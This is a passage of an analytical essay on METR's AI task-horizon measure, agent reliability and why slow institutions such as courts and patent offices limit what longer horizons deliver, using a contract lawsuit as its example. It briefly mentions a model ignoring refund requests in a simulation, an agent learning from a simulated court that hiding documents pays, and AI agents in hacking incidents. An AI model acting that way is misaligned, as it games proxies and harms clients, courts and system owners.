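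Part of the gap may come from how people measure task length. METR times newcomers, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make the same code changes. Forty hours is 18 times the calculated 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. If OpenAI counts the time its own experienced researchers would need, the difference in speed could explain nearly all the gap at a 50% success rate. It could not fully explain a 33-fold gap at 80%, so Naam's argument is stronger for work that has to be reliable.

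His argument about slow growth is less secure. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the rise in success. But people who come to trust an agent may instead give it harder jobs, which would hold its success rate down even as the agent improves.

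The difference between the two horizons matters a great deal to a law firm. Suppose legal work were like the work at OpenAI, and a firm divided the 339 hours of a contract case into 16-minute pieces to get 80% reliability. The agent would get roughly 250 of the 1,270 or so pieces wrong, and someone would have to find the mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that finished-looking work can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct.

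Success also varied with the kind of work. TechRadar reports that agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor the training of a model, 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure, but only 25% of assignments to write code for running finished models. On the October curve, an agent's success rate would fall from 79% to 25% if its tasks became about 40 times longer. The comparison is rough because the kinds of work may also differ in length, but it suggests that the length of a legal task in hours isn't enough to predict whether an agent can do it.

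Communication and analysis are closer to a lawyer's work than coding is, so agents' higher success rates on them are encouraging. But colleagues may judge a summary leniently, while an opposing lawyer searches a brief for mistakes. An agent with a low success rate can still be useful. Infobae reports that in an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. A lawyer who checks every draft could find an agent very valuable long before a client could safely rely on it alone.

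### Judgment without an answer key

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that no program could score. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Both tasks have legal counterparts. A lawyer planning discovery decides which questions are worth asking, much as someone designing an evaluation does. Judges weigh arguments, and so do lawyers when they choose which three of ten possible grounds to appeal on. An agent could write all ten grounds well and still choose the wrong three.

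Models' evaluation designs have improved, although none was good enough for METR to use. METR rates the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas those of a year earlier were clearly below it. But a rating by a few researchers is a much coarser measure than a time horizon, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends for this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

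These tasks test judgment when feedback is unclear but not late, since METR's researchers can read a design and give their opinion the same day. Lawyers often wait a long time for a result and then can't tell which of their choices produced it. AI developers face the same two problems when they choose a research direction, because an experiment may take months and its failure may have several causes.

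### Another kind of horizon

In 2020, years before METR's chart, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra used the word "horizon" for this problem of feedback. Her term *effective horizon length* describes how long it takes to learn whether a change in a model's behaviour helped or hurt. The longer this takes, the less a model learns from a given amount of experience, and the more expensive it is to train.

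METR's scale counts working time, not waiting time, so a long task can have quick feedback and a short task can have slow feedback, as in these illustrations.

| Task | Working time | When the person learns whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a complex program | A week | Minutes after each repair, by running a test |
| Writing the opening brief of an appeal | Several days | About a year later, when the court decides |
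| Choosing whether to accept a settlement | An hour | Possibly never, because accepting it ends the case |

Even a very long wait may not provide an answer if the case settles. If the supplier accepts $300,000, nobody finds out what a jury would have awarded. The supplier's lawyer can compare the sum with verdicts in similar cases, but those cases had different facts and judges.

Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon on METR's tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Less than two months later, after Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative. Her experience is a reason not to assume that progress will soon slow. But it comes from software, where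 a model can get feedback in seconds, and does not show how fast agents will improve at work where feedback takes years.

### Why a verdict teaches an agent so little

In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt a task, score the result, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can make thousands of attempts at coding tasks in a day, but the median time from filing a real civil lawsuit to the start of the trial is 33.7 months. Developers would probably have replaced the model several times before there was a verdict to score.

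Running many lawsuits at once would not shorten this feedback delay. A thousand agents could start a thousand cases today, but developers would still receive most of the verdicts about three years from now. Meanwhile, each agent would work without lessons from the others' cases. Bad experiments would also harm real clients, and no lawyer could ethically use a weak argument in a client's case just to learn how badly it would fail.

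The verdict also provides very little information, because it is a single win or loss for one side's 339 hours of work, including hundreds of choices about documents, witnesses and arguments. If the supplier loses, the cause may be a poor deposition question, an unsympathetic jury or a debt that the customer never owed. An agent that treats every choice in a winning case as good will learn to repeat some mistakes.

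Averaging out the luck would take many cases. Suppose a new way of preparing witnesses raises a lawyer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. A standard statistical test would need about 1,560 trials with the new method and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The total of 3,120 is more than twice the 1,453 civil cases that ended at trial in a year in all the federal courts outside Northern Florida. Developers don't need statistical proof before each adjustment to a model, but the results they learn from would be just as noisy.

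Few lawsuits reach a verdict, and parties who settle often keep the terms private. Training only on verdicts would leave out the most common kind of outcome and overrepresent unusually close or bitter disputes.

### Substitutes for a verdict

Developers can avoid the wait by using cases that have already ended. They can give a model the file as it stood before a ruling, ask it to predict what the judge did, and score the answer at once. Plenty of material is available, since Shah and Levy tracked more than 4.5 million federal cases. Rulings on motions are especially useful because they address narrower questions than verdicts do, so it is easier to see which argument failed.

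Past records show only what happened after the lawyers' actual choices. If a lawyer never asked for the customer's emails, the file can't show what they contained or how they would have changed the trial. A model can therefore learn to predict rulings without learning how to obtain better ones. Developers also have to keep the answer out of the model's training data, or it may remember a published judgment instead of predicting the ruling.

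In a simulation, one AI can play the opponent and another the judge, so an agent can conduct the same dispute a thousand times with a different strategy each time. Computer programs can run all the steps in hours. But the agent learns to beat the simulated judge, whose weaknesses may differ from a real judge's. Claude Opus 5 ignored refund requests in a simulated vending business partly because it saw no clear penalty for doing so. Similarly, if a simulated court never punishes a lawyer for hiding a document, an agent can learn that hiding documents works.

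Experienced lawyers could grade an agent's work instead. Reading 10,000 short drafts at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's working time. Thirty lawyers could finish in about a month, so the agent would learn what experts think of its drafts without waiting for a court. The graders could also explain which paragraphs are weak, information that a jury's verdict doesn't provide.

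Approval from the lawyers who grade the work is still only a proxy for winning. They may reward a confident style or a long list of authorities that would not persuade a judge. In the experiments on political persuasion, people were largely unable to tell when an AI was making things up. Lawyers who check the citations should do better, but checking takes time, and it can't show how a particular witness will behave under questioning two years later. Graders also disagree, especially on strategy, so the agent may learn the panel's average preferences.

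Developers can combine these methods, for example by training an agent on past rulings, letting it practise against simulated opponents, and having lawyers grade the decisions that the simulation handles badly. They could then follow a few real cases to the end to check whether the agents that do best in training also do best in court. Only this final check, not the training, would take years.

### Does skill with quick feedback carry over?

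Finally, an agent trained mostly on code and maths may also become better at law, because planning, careful reading and noticing one's own mistakes are useful in all three. If enough of these skills transfer, developers will need little feedback from courts.

There is some evidence that agents are also improving at work without quick feedback. The task horizon for operating a computer started far below the one for software but grew at a similar rate. At OpenAI, agents complete a larger share of their communication and analysis tasks than of some coding tasks, although code is usually easier to check. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations have also improved. OpenAI's researchers describe an early change in how they develop ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, those who worked on the first stage of training credited people with all the central ideas they could identify. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in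 November, Infobae reports that some had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex. One said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

None of these examples separates transfer from the effects of direct training. Computer use can also be scored automatically, and developers may have trained their models directly on communication, analysis or the design of evaluations. OpenAI's researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. An experiment could settle the question by training two copies of a model, one with extra coding practice and one without, and having lawyers grade both on legal strategy.

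AI has progressed fastest in programming and maths, which is evidence against broad transfer. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found an acceleration in three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in those fields. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR's evaluation-design results fit this pattern, as do OpenAI researchers' complaints that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that needs close review. Models that can do a week's programming still struggle to propose one useful test, which suggests that general ability does not transfer fully.

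A gap at one moment doesn't establish that transfer is weak, because a skill could improve as fast as software and stay two years behind it, as computer use seemed to do. The flat 80% horizon at OpenAI is more worrying for anyone who expects agents to run lawsuits alone, because it suggests that reliability may lag even on tasks close to the ones developers train for. But that evidence comes from a few months of data at one company, and the tasks kept changing.

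Partial transfer seems more likely than either extreme. Drafting and research should benefit most, because a lawyer can check a citation or a contract clause within minutes, which lets developers train agents directly on those tasks. Choosing when to sue, settle or appeal should improve more slowly, but those choices take few hours. In the survey of trial lawyers, settlement accounts for 24 of the 339 hours up to the end of a trial. An agent could therefore take over most of a lawyer's working time while a person still made the decisions that matter most to the client.

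## What the cases share, and how far the horizon trend can be extended

Court cases, regulations, patents and ballot measures usually take far longer than the work that goes into them. The table compares the cases so far. Effort is the work of one side or one office, and the waiting share is calculated as if all of that work were on the critical path. Cells are empty where no figure exists.

| Case | Effort, hours | Elapsed time | Waiting share | Source of the wait | Who can shorten it | Effect of AI on the wait so far |
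|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract case, filing to trial | 339 | 33.7 months | 94% | Court calendar, the opponent | The court, or both sides by settling | No clear change |
| Federal rule, start to final rule | | 4.3 years | | Agency workload, White House review, comment period | The agency, the White House | Unknown |
| Ordinary patent, filing to first response | 19 | 22 months | 99.5% | Queue of earlier applications | The patent office | Unclear |
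| Dismissal claim in Australia | | | | Queue at the tribunal | The tribunal and whoever funds it | Probably longer |
| Simulated vending business | 5 | 67 simulated days | 98.7% | Replies and deliveries | The simulation's designers | None, since the designers set the delays |
| California ballot initiative | | 490 days | At least 63% | State checks, fixed election date | The Legislature | None known |
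| Rise in support for same-sex marriage | | 26 years | | Slow change across a whole population | Nobody in particular | None, since the rise ended in 2022 |
| Construction arbitration on documents | | About 67 days | | Exchange of documents, the arbitrator | The parties, if they agree | 20% to 50% shorter, on figures from the provider and a law firm |
| Emergency court order (invented example) | 16 | 24 hours | 33% | The judge | The judge | |
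| Vote to end martial law in Seoul | | 153 minutes | | Little waiting, mostly travel | Lawmakers, soldiers, police | None known |

In the cases with figures for both effort and elapsed time, the effort never exceeds about two months of one person's full-time work, while the elapsed time ranges from a day to almost three years. Working hours are a poor predictor of waiting time. For example, an ordinary patent application takes about an eighteenth as much work as one side of the contract case, but the applicant waits nearly two-thirds as long for a first response as the supplier waits for a trial.

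In most of these cases, someone other than the agent's user controls the wait. In arbitration, though, the parties can jointly choose a faster procedure, and this is the only case in which AI has plausibly shortened the whole process. The association that runs the arbitration rebuilt its procedure around AI, and both sides opted in. At the Australian tribunal, applicants took up AI before the tribunal did, and the wait grew. Two cases can't establish a rule, especially when the arbitration figures come from the provider itself and the tribunal's longer wait coincided with budget cuts. But both fit the formula T = E + L. L can fall for everyone in the queue if the institution that decides uses AI, but if only the people who file use it, E falls for them and L may rise for everyone.

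### Three inferences from a longer horizon

A doubling of the best task horizon is direct evidence only about whether an agent can do the work a lawsuit requires. The claims that its user will get a judgment sooner, or can bring a thousand lawsuits at once, each need different evidence.

Even for the work, the success rate matters as much as the length. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and the output is hard to check. With the β of 0.86 used earlier, an agent with a 40-hour horizon reaches that rate only on tasks of up to about 26 minutes. It would need a horizon of about 31,000 hours to do the whole 339-hour case at 98%. METR doesn't trust its curve at such extremes, so these numbers only roughly show how far an even chance of success is from a rate a client could rely on.

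People can benefit from agents long before then. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, although the agents complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own.

Whether the judgment comes sooner depends on the critical path, and the formula for elapsed time doesn't include the horizon. A longer horizon can remove pauses in which an agent waits for its user to take over a difficult step, but not the months both spend waiting for the court.

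Software is a useful comparison because agents are unusually good at it and no judge has to approve the result. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) examined whether organisations have started to build software with agents instead of buying it. One open-source project produced 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public development, for 12 applications meant to rival products such as Photoshop and Word. The median application was 50% ready for real work, according to the project's own roadmaps.

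Customers' buying habits have changed more slowly than the way software is written. In a survey of organisations, 32% of respondents said they had forgone at least one software purchase because they could build the function with agents. But purchased packages rose from 46.3% of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025. That statistic values in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so it would not rise if the same staff built more with agents. Even so, there has not yet been a general shift away from buying software, the sector where horizons have grown fastest. Customers still have to test a new program, connect it to their other systems and decide whether to trust it.

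Pursuing many matters at once depends mainly on the price of running copies and on whether anyone has to supervise them, and it doesn't require a long horizon. According to Lee, the model behind the original ChatGPT could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, yet the share of federal plaintiffs without lawyers began to climb after its release. Those plaintiffs did the rest of the work themselves. A longer horizon increases the size of the matter that a copy can handle before a person has to step in. An agent with a one-hour horizon might send ten thousand debt-collection letters, while one that could reliably do 339 hours of legal work might run the lawsuits against everyone who didn't pay.

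### From a working week to a working year

Suppose the horizon is 40 hours today and doubles every 3.6 months, as press reports suggest. The time until it reaches H hours is then

3.6 · log₂(H / 40) months

The results illustrate what the trend would imply and are not a forecast. The horizon would reach 167 hours, or a working month, after about 7 months. It would reach the 339 hours of the contract case after 11 months, and it would reach 2,000 hours, or a working year, after about 20 months. Other defensible assumptions give different dates.

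| Assumption | Months until 167 hours | Months until 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | 7 | 20 |
| The true horizon is 92 hours | 3 | 16 |
| The true horizon is 17 hours | 12 | 25 |
| Doubling every 129 days | 9 | 24 |
| Doubling every 207 days | 14 | 38 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 16 | 29 |
| 2.2 hours now, doubling every 5 months | 31 | 49 |

The starting points of 17 and 92 hours reflect the possible error in human times calculated by ErnestScribbler. The 129-day doubling time is Malo and colleagues' estimate from models released since 2023, and the 207-day one is from METR's original paper. The 80% row assumes that the 50% horizon stays 5.6 times as long as the 80% one, which is the ratio for the model with the longest horizon in Malo and colleagues' data. The last row uses the rough 50% horizon and growth rate calculated from OpenAI's real assignments.

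The task horizon could therefore reach a working year in 16 months, or it could take more than four years. Forecasts based on the original trend have so far been too slow. In its 2025 paper, METR projected a horizon of one working month in 2030. In April 2026, Lee calculated that a doubling time of six or seven months would bring week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. By November, the press was reporting that the horizon had reached a week.

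Growth could speed up further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI by October 2026. If horizons kept pace with the index, they would double in little more than half the time. The 3.6-month figure may already include some of that acceleration, so applying the full speed-up to it could count part of it twice.

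Outsiders can't fully check this finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

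*METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. Developers can multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly while that share is small, but after that it can grow only about as fast as their total budget. The doubling time reported in November does not yet show this slowdown.

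Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the curve. A system that could do anything a person can would have no upper limit on its horizon, so METR thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential. But there is little data on when or how sharply that would happen. In one well-known forecasting model, changing a single assumption about this speedup moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

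Measuring a one-year horizon would be very hard even if an agent reached it. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of one human attempt at a 160-hour task at $8,000 or more. At the same rate, a 2,000-hour task would cost $100,000 per attempt, and each person would need a year to finish it. If the trend continued, the horizon would grow tenfold in that year. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time beyond 30 minutes, which gives some support for extending the trend, but METR's hardest tasks in April took people only about 30 hours.

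The lawsuit is easier to project. If the supplier sued on 20 November 2026, the day Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update, a median wait would put the trial in September 2029. By then the horizon in the illustration would have doubled more than nine times, to about 26,000 hours, or 13 working years. The latency would still be 967 days, and once an agent can do all 339 hours of the work instantly, longer horizons don't bring the trial forward.

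Those 967 days do give the supplier time to find a better agent. The survey of trial lawyers puts the trial stage at 142.5 hours, which the illustrative horizon would pass in under seven months. A supplier whose agent can barely handle the opening papers when the case starts might therefore have one that can prepare the trial long before the court is ready to hold it. Both parties to a slow matter have to guess what agents will be able to do when each stage arrives.

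### When many matters make up for slow ones

Suppose a company files ten lawsuits a month and each takes 33.7 months. It waits almost three years for its first result, then gets ten a month. By Little's law, it then has about 337 cases open at any time. A company that collects thousands of debts goes through the long wait only once, at the start, and afterwards its results depend on how many cases it can keep going. The supplier has only one large unpaid bill, so it can't make up for the wait by running more cases.

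So parallel work makes up for slow work when each result adds to the total and none has to arrive by a particular date. It helps much less when the work has to happen in order. If a campaign group needs an appeals court to settle one legal question before it can raise the next, and each case takes four years, three questions take twelve years, even with a thousand agents working on the first.

It can also help when one success out of many is enough. A group with a 10% chance of persuading a judge to block a rule would have a 72% chance of at least one success before 12 judges if their decisions were independent. They rarely would be, because judges read one another's opinions. And if the chance is only 10% because the legal argument is weak, the argument will be weak before all 12. The agency can also appeal a single order blocking the rule.

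Cases in the same court compete for its time, as in the queues at patent offices and tribunals. Federal district courts outside Northern Florida ended only 1,453 civil cases at trial in the year to September 2025. A thousand extra cases that all needed a trial would have raised that number by more than two-thirds. At the 0.7% rate for ordinary cases, about seven of them would reach trial. But parties often settle because they expect a trial if they don't. If a trial is obviously years away, a defendant in any of the thousand cases has less reason to offer a good settlement.

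An electorate has a similar limit. If ten campaigns each want a 14-minute conversation with the same voter, they are asking for two hours and 20 minutes in total, and the voter may talk to one of them or to none. Campaigns in ten different countries don't have this problem, because each has its own voters and its own election day. Sharing one electorate therefore limits what parallel agents can do for someone seeking power over a single country. A national election, a constitutional ruling and a vote in parliament each have a single decision-maker, and each can settle more than a thousand small lawsuits combined.

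A company can divide work among many agents more easily than it can divide its reputation. Suppose each matter carries a 0.1% chance of a mistake serious enough to discredit whoever runs the agents. Across a thousand matters, the chance of at least one such mistake is 63%. If a thousand separate people ran one matter each, about one of them would be discredited on average. If one company ran them all, the same mistake could make judges and customers suspicious of the other 999 matters. The Minnesota judge's order to shred any further filings from Donald Sauve would have covered a good claim as well as a bad one.

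Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. In a law firm with a thousand human lawyers, some will spot a trick that others miss. But if one copy of an agent accepts a misleading settlement offer, others probably will too, and a defendant's lawyer who discovers this can use it in every case. Varying the instructions or using several models would reduce this risk, though perhaps not by much, since METR finds that different models' performance on its tasks is also correlated.

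Finally, agents' work costs money even when waiting is free. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At the median rate, the 42 working days of the contract case would cost about $100,000, and a thousand such cases about $100 million. Legal drafting would probably cost far less, because these researchers' agents run large amounts of code, but a client who can afford one well-run lawsuit may still be unable to afford a thousand.

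### Do institutions set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI's effects will come slowly in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption takes decades because people, organisations and laws change slowly. A steeper line on METR's chart would mean faster progress in methods, which wouldn't necessarily make courts or ministries adapt any faster.

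Kapoor also doubts how much the methods have improved for open-ended work. According to Newsroom America, he welcomed the more creative tests in METR's November update and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached a partly similar conclusion from much more optimistic premises. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he asks how much extra intelligence helps when something else limits the work. The limits he lists are the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human laws and consent, and the laws of physics. For example, an experiment on living cells takes as long as the cells take to grow, however clever the scientist is. But Amodei also expected intelligence to get around many of these limits over time.

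The court data fit this reading so far. The median time to a federal civil trial has stayed between 33 and 36 months since 2022, while the longest horizon on METR's chart has grown from under a minute to about a week. The figures on software purchases also fit, though the national accounts could miss some of the software firms build for themselves.

But some parties can avoid the slow institution. Two companies can write an arbitration clause into their contract, an agency can publish a direct final rule, and a government might one day replace the officials whose consent now takes time. Where a single organisation controls the whole process, there may be few waits to avoid. Anthropic, for example, doesn't need an opponent's reply or a judge's ruling before it trains its next model, and The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence there of significant bottlenecks that would stop further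 progress in AI capabilities.

Slow institutions also delay only what needs their approval. An agent can break into a computer system without a court's permission, but a victim who sues afterwards has to wait for the court to act. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing for lawful uses of AI in law and politics than for attacks on the people and systems that law and politics depend on. Amodei's later position reflects some of this worry. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, he called on all the leading developers to slow down together, according to The Indian Express.

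### Do long projects come apart into short ones?

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo proposed calling an AI system a *t-AGI* (for artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. He expected a one-hour AGI to give legal opinions, a one-day AGI to negotiate business deals and a one-month AGI to supervise large projects. He thought a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because even projects that take decades can almost always be divided into parts that don't require the full context.

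On this reading, the length of a task depends almost entirely on the hours of work it takes, not on the time that passes before it is finished. A business deal that takes eight hours of work spread over six weeks is a one-day task. The 26-year rise in American support for same-sex marriage would count as a very large number of conversations, speeches and lawsuits, each short enough for an agent to attempt. On Ngo's view, an agent would be expected to become useful in such a campaign long before its horizon reached 26 years.

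But Ngo's threshold is much stricter than METR's. An agent that succeeds at half of 2,000-hour software tasks doesn't necessarily beat most experts at most kinds of year-long work, so the 20 months in the illustration are not an estimate of when a one-year AGI will arrive. Ngo also considered coherence over time a very difficult problem, and predicted that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still be better than AI at robustly pursuing a plan over several days. In a comment, he guessed that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half, which is slower than the tenfold growth per year implied by a 3.6-month doubling time.

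A commenter on Ngo's essay objected that what a person does during a month-long task matters more than the task's length. He had once spent a month or two designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. By the end he could answer a new question about it almost at once, because he had built up a set of concepts that existed nowhere else. Summarising a 10,000-page book might also take a month, but he expected AI to be able to do that long before it could do the design work. Ngo replied that AI would soon write a passable summary, but that it would take longer for AI to beat an expert who had spent a month on the book, since the expert would also have built up connected ideas about it.

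A lawsuit contains both kinds of work. Sorting 50,000 emails by date and subject is easy to divide among copies of an agent, but working out why the customer stopped paying may not be. A lawyer who has spent two years on the case might hear one answer in a deposition and realise that it contradicts a delivery note from the first month. An agent that receives only that day's transcript would miss the contradiction. One that could search the whole file might find it, but only if it identified the delivery note as relevant. We don't know how much legal work is like the lidar, and we can't find out from the survey of lawyers' hours, because it counts an hour of sorting the same as an hour of insight.

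### Does the chart reach this kind of work?

The sharpest critics don't accept the horizon as a measure of long work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on five differences between METR's tasks and real ones that METR's own 2025 paper lists. A program can score every one of METR's tasks, and no other agent takes part. Few of the tasks make the agent ration a limited resource, few punish a single mistake severely, and the environment generally changes only when the agent acts.

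Each of these matters in the contract case. The customer is another agent with opposing aims, the supplier's legal budget is limited, a missed deadline can end an appeal, and the law may change while the parties wait. METR also scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they share such features of real work. Witkin points out that no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. He thinks this should have been the headline result.

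In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects to the premise that human time measures difficulty. One of METR's tasks is to write software that matches payments across time zones and currencies. Experts working from a 3,000-word specification took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. The supplier's lawyer has no complete specification for winning a lawsuit, so even a legal task that takes as long may be a different kind of problem.

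METR is also cautious about extending the trend, and its note calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". The set of tasks that METR samples from isn't well defined, so two reasonable ways of extending it to longer work could produce quite different trends. When Second Thoughts published *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* in 2025, many readers had taken METR's chart as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years. The article argues that the study provides little evidence on that question, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

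Some of these criticisms are out of date. The 30% figure comes from models of early 2025 or before, when the best horizon was about an hour. Witkin also objects that METR recruited its human testers largely through its own network and paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. But METR also paid bonuses for finishing quickly, and if testers slowed down by the same proportion on every task, the doubling time would be unchanged. According to METR, even errors that grew with task length wouldn't affect the long-run doubling time much, because its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000.

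His point about other agents is harder to answer. METR can make its tasks longer and measure human completion times more accurately, but the results will still be little evidence of how well an agent negotiates unless the tasks include someone to negotiate with. Testing against simulated opponents would be quicker than testing against real ones, but METR would then have to show that an agent that does well against them also does well against people.

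Naam takes a position between the critics and the forecasters. By his figures, *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of very rapid progress, puts the length of real tasks that agents can do more than a hundred times too high. He concedes that exponential growth can close that gap in seven doublings, which would take about two years at 3.6 months each, or far longer if the doublings on real work are much slower.

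### The facts in dispute

Ngo and Witkin disagree about whether skill at self-contained tasks carries over to work with other people. One could test this by giving agents with different horizons the same small disputes to settle with human opponents. If the agents with longer horizons got clearly better settlements, METR's chart would be informative about negotiation even though its tasks involve none. Anthropic's office market is weak evidence for this, since the larger model earned a couple of dollars more on the same items. But both sides used agents, and nobody had much reason to stall.

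Ngo and his commenter disagree about whether someone can put the pieces of a long project back together. Lawyers could test this on finished cases by giving some agents one stage at a time and others the whole file from the start. If the agents working in stages prepared for trial as well as the others, a 40-hour horizon would already cover much of a lawsuit. If they repeatedly missed connections between stages, the 339 hours of total effort would be the better measure. The test would need cases with thorough records.

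Narayanan and Kapoor's main disagreement with people who expect rapid change is over whether the waits will stay as they are. The best evidence will come from institutions that adopt AI themselves. If a federal court cut its time to trial from 34 months to 17 without more reversals on appeal, that would raise the limit on the supplier's speed more than any increase in the horizon could. So far, the evidence is mostly about smaller steps, such as routine notices at the patent office and documents-only arbitrations.

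People can agree on the length of the horizon and still disagree about all of this. Someone who expects agents to handle tasks that take a person a working year by mid-2028 may also expect the supplier to wait until September 2029 for a trial. Someone who thinks METR's chart exaggerates real ability tenfold may still worry about what a ruler could do with loyal AI systems and nobody to refuse an order. Knowing when the horizon will next double would not settle how long the supplier will wait or what such a ruler could do.
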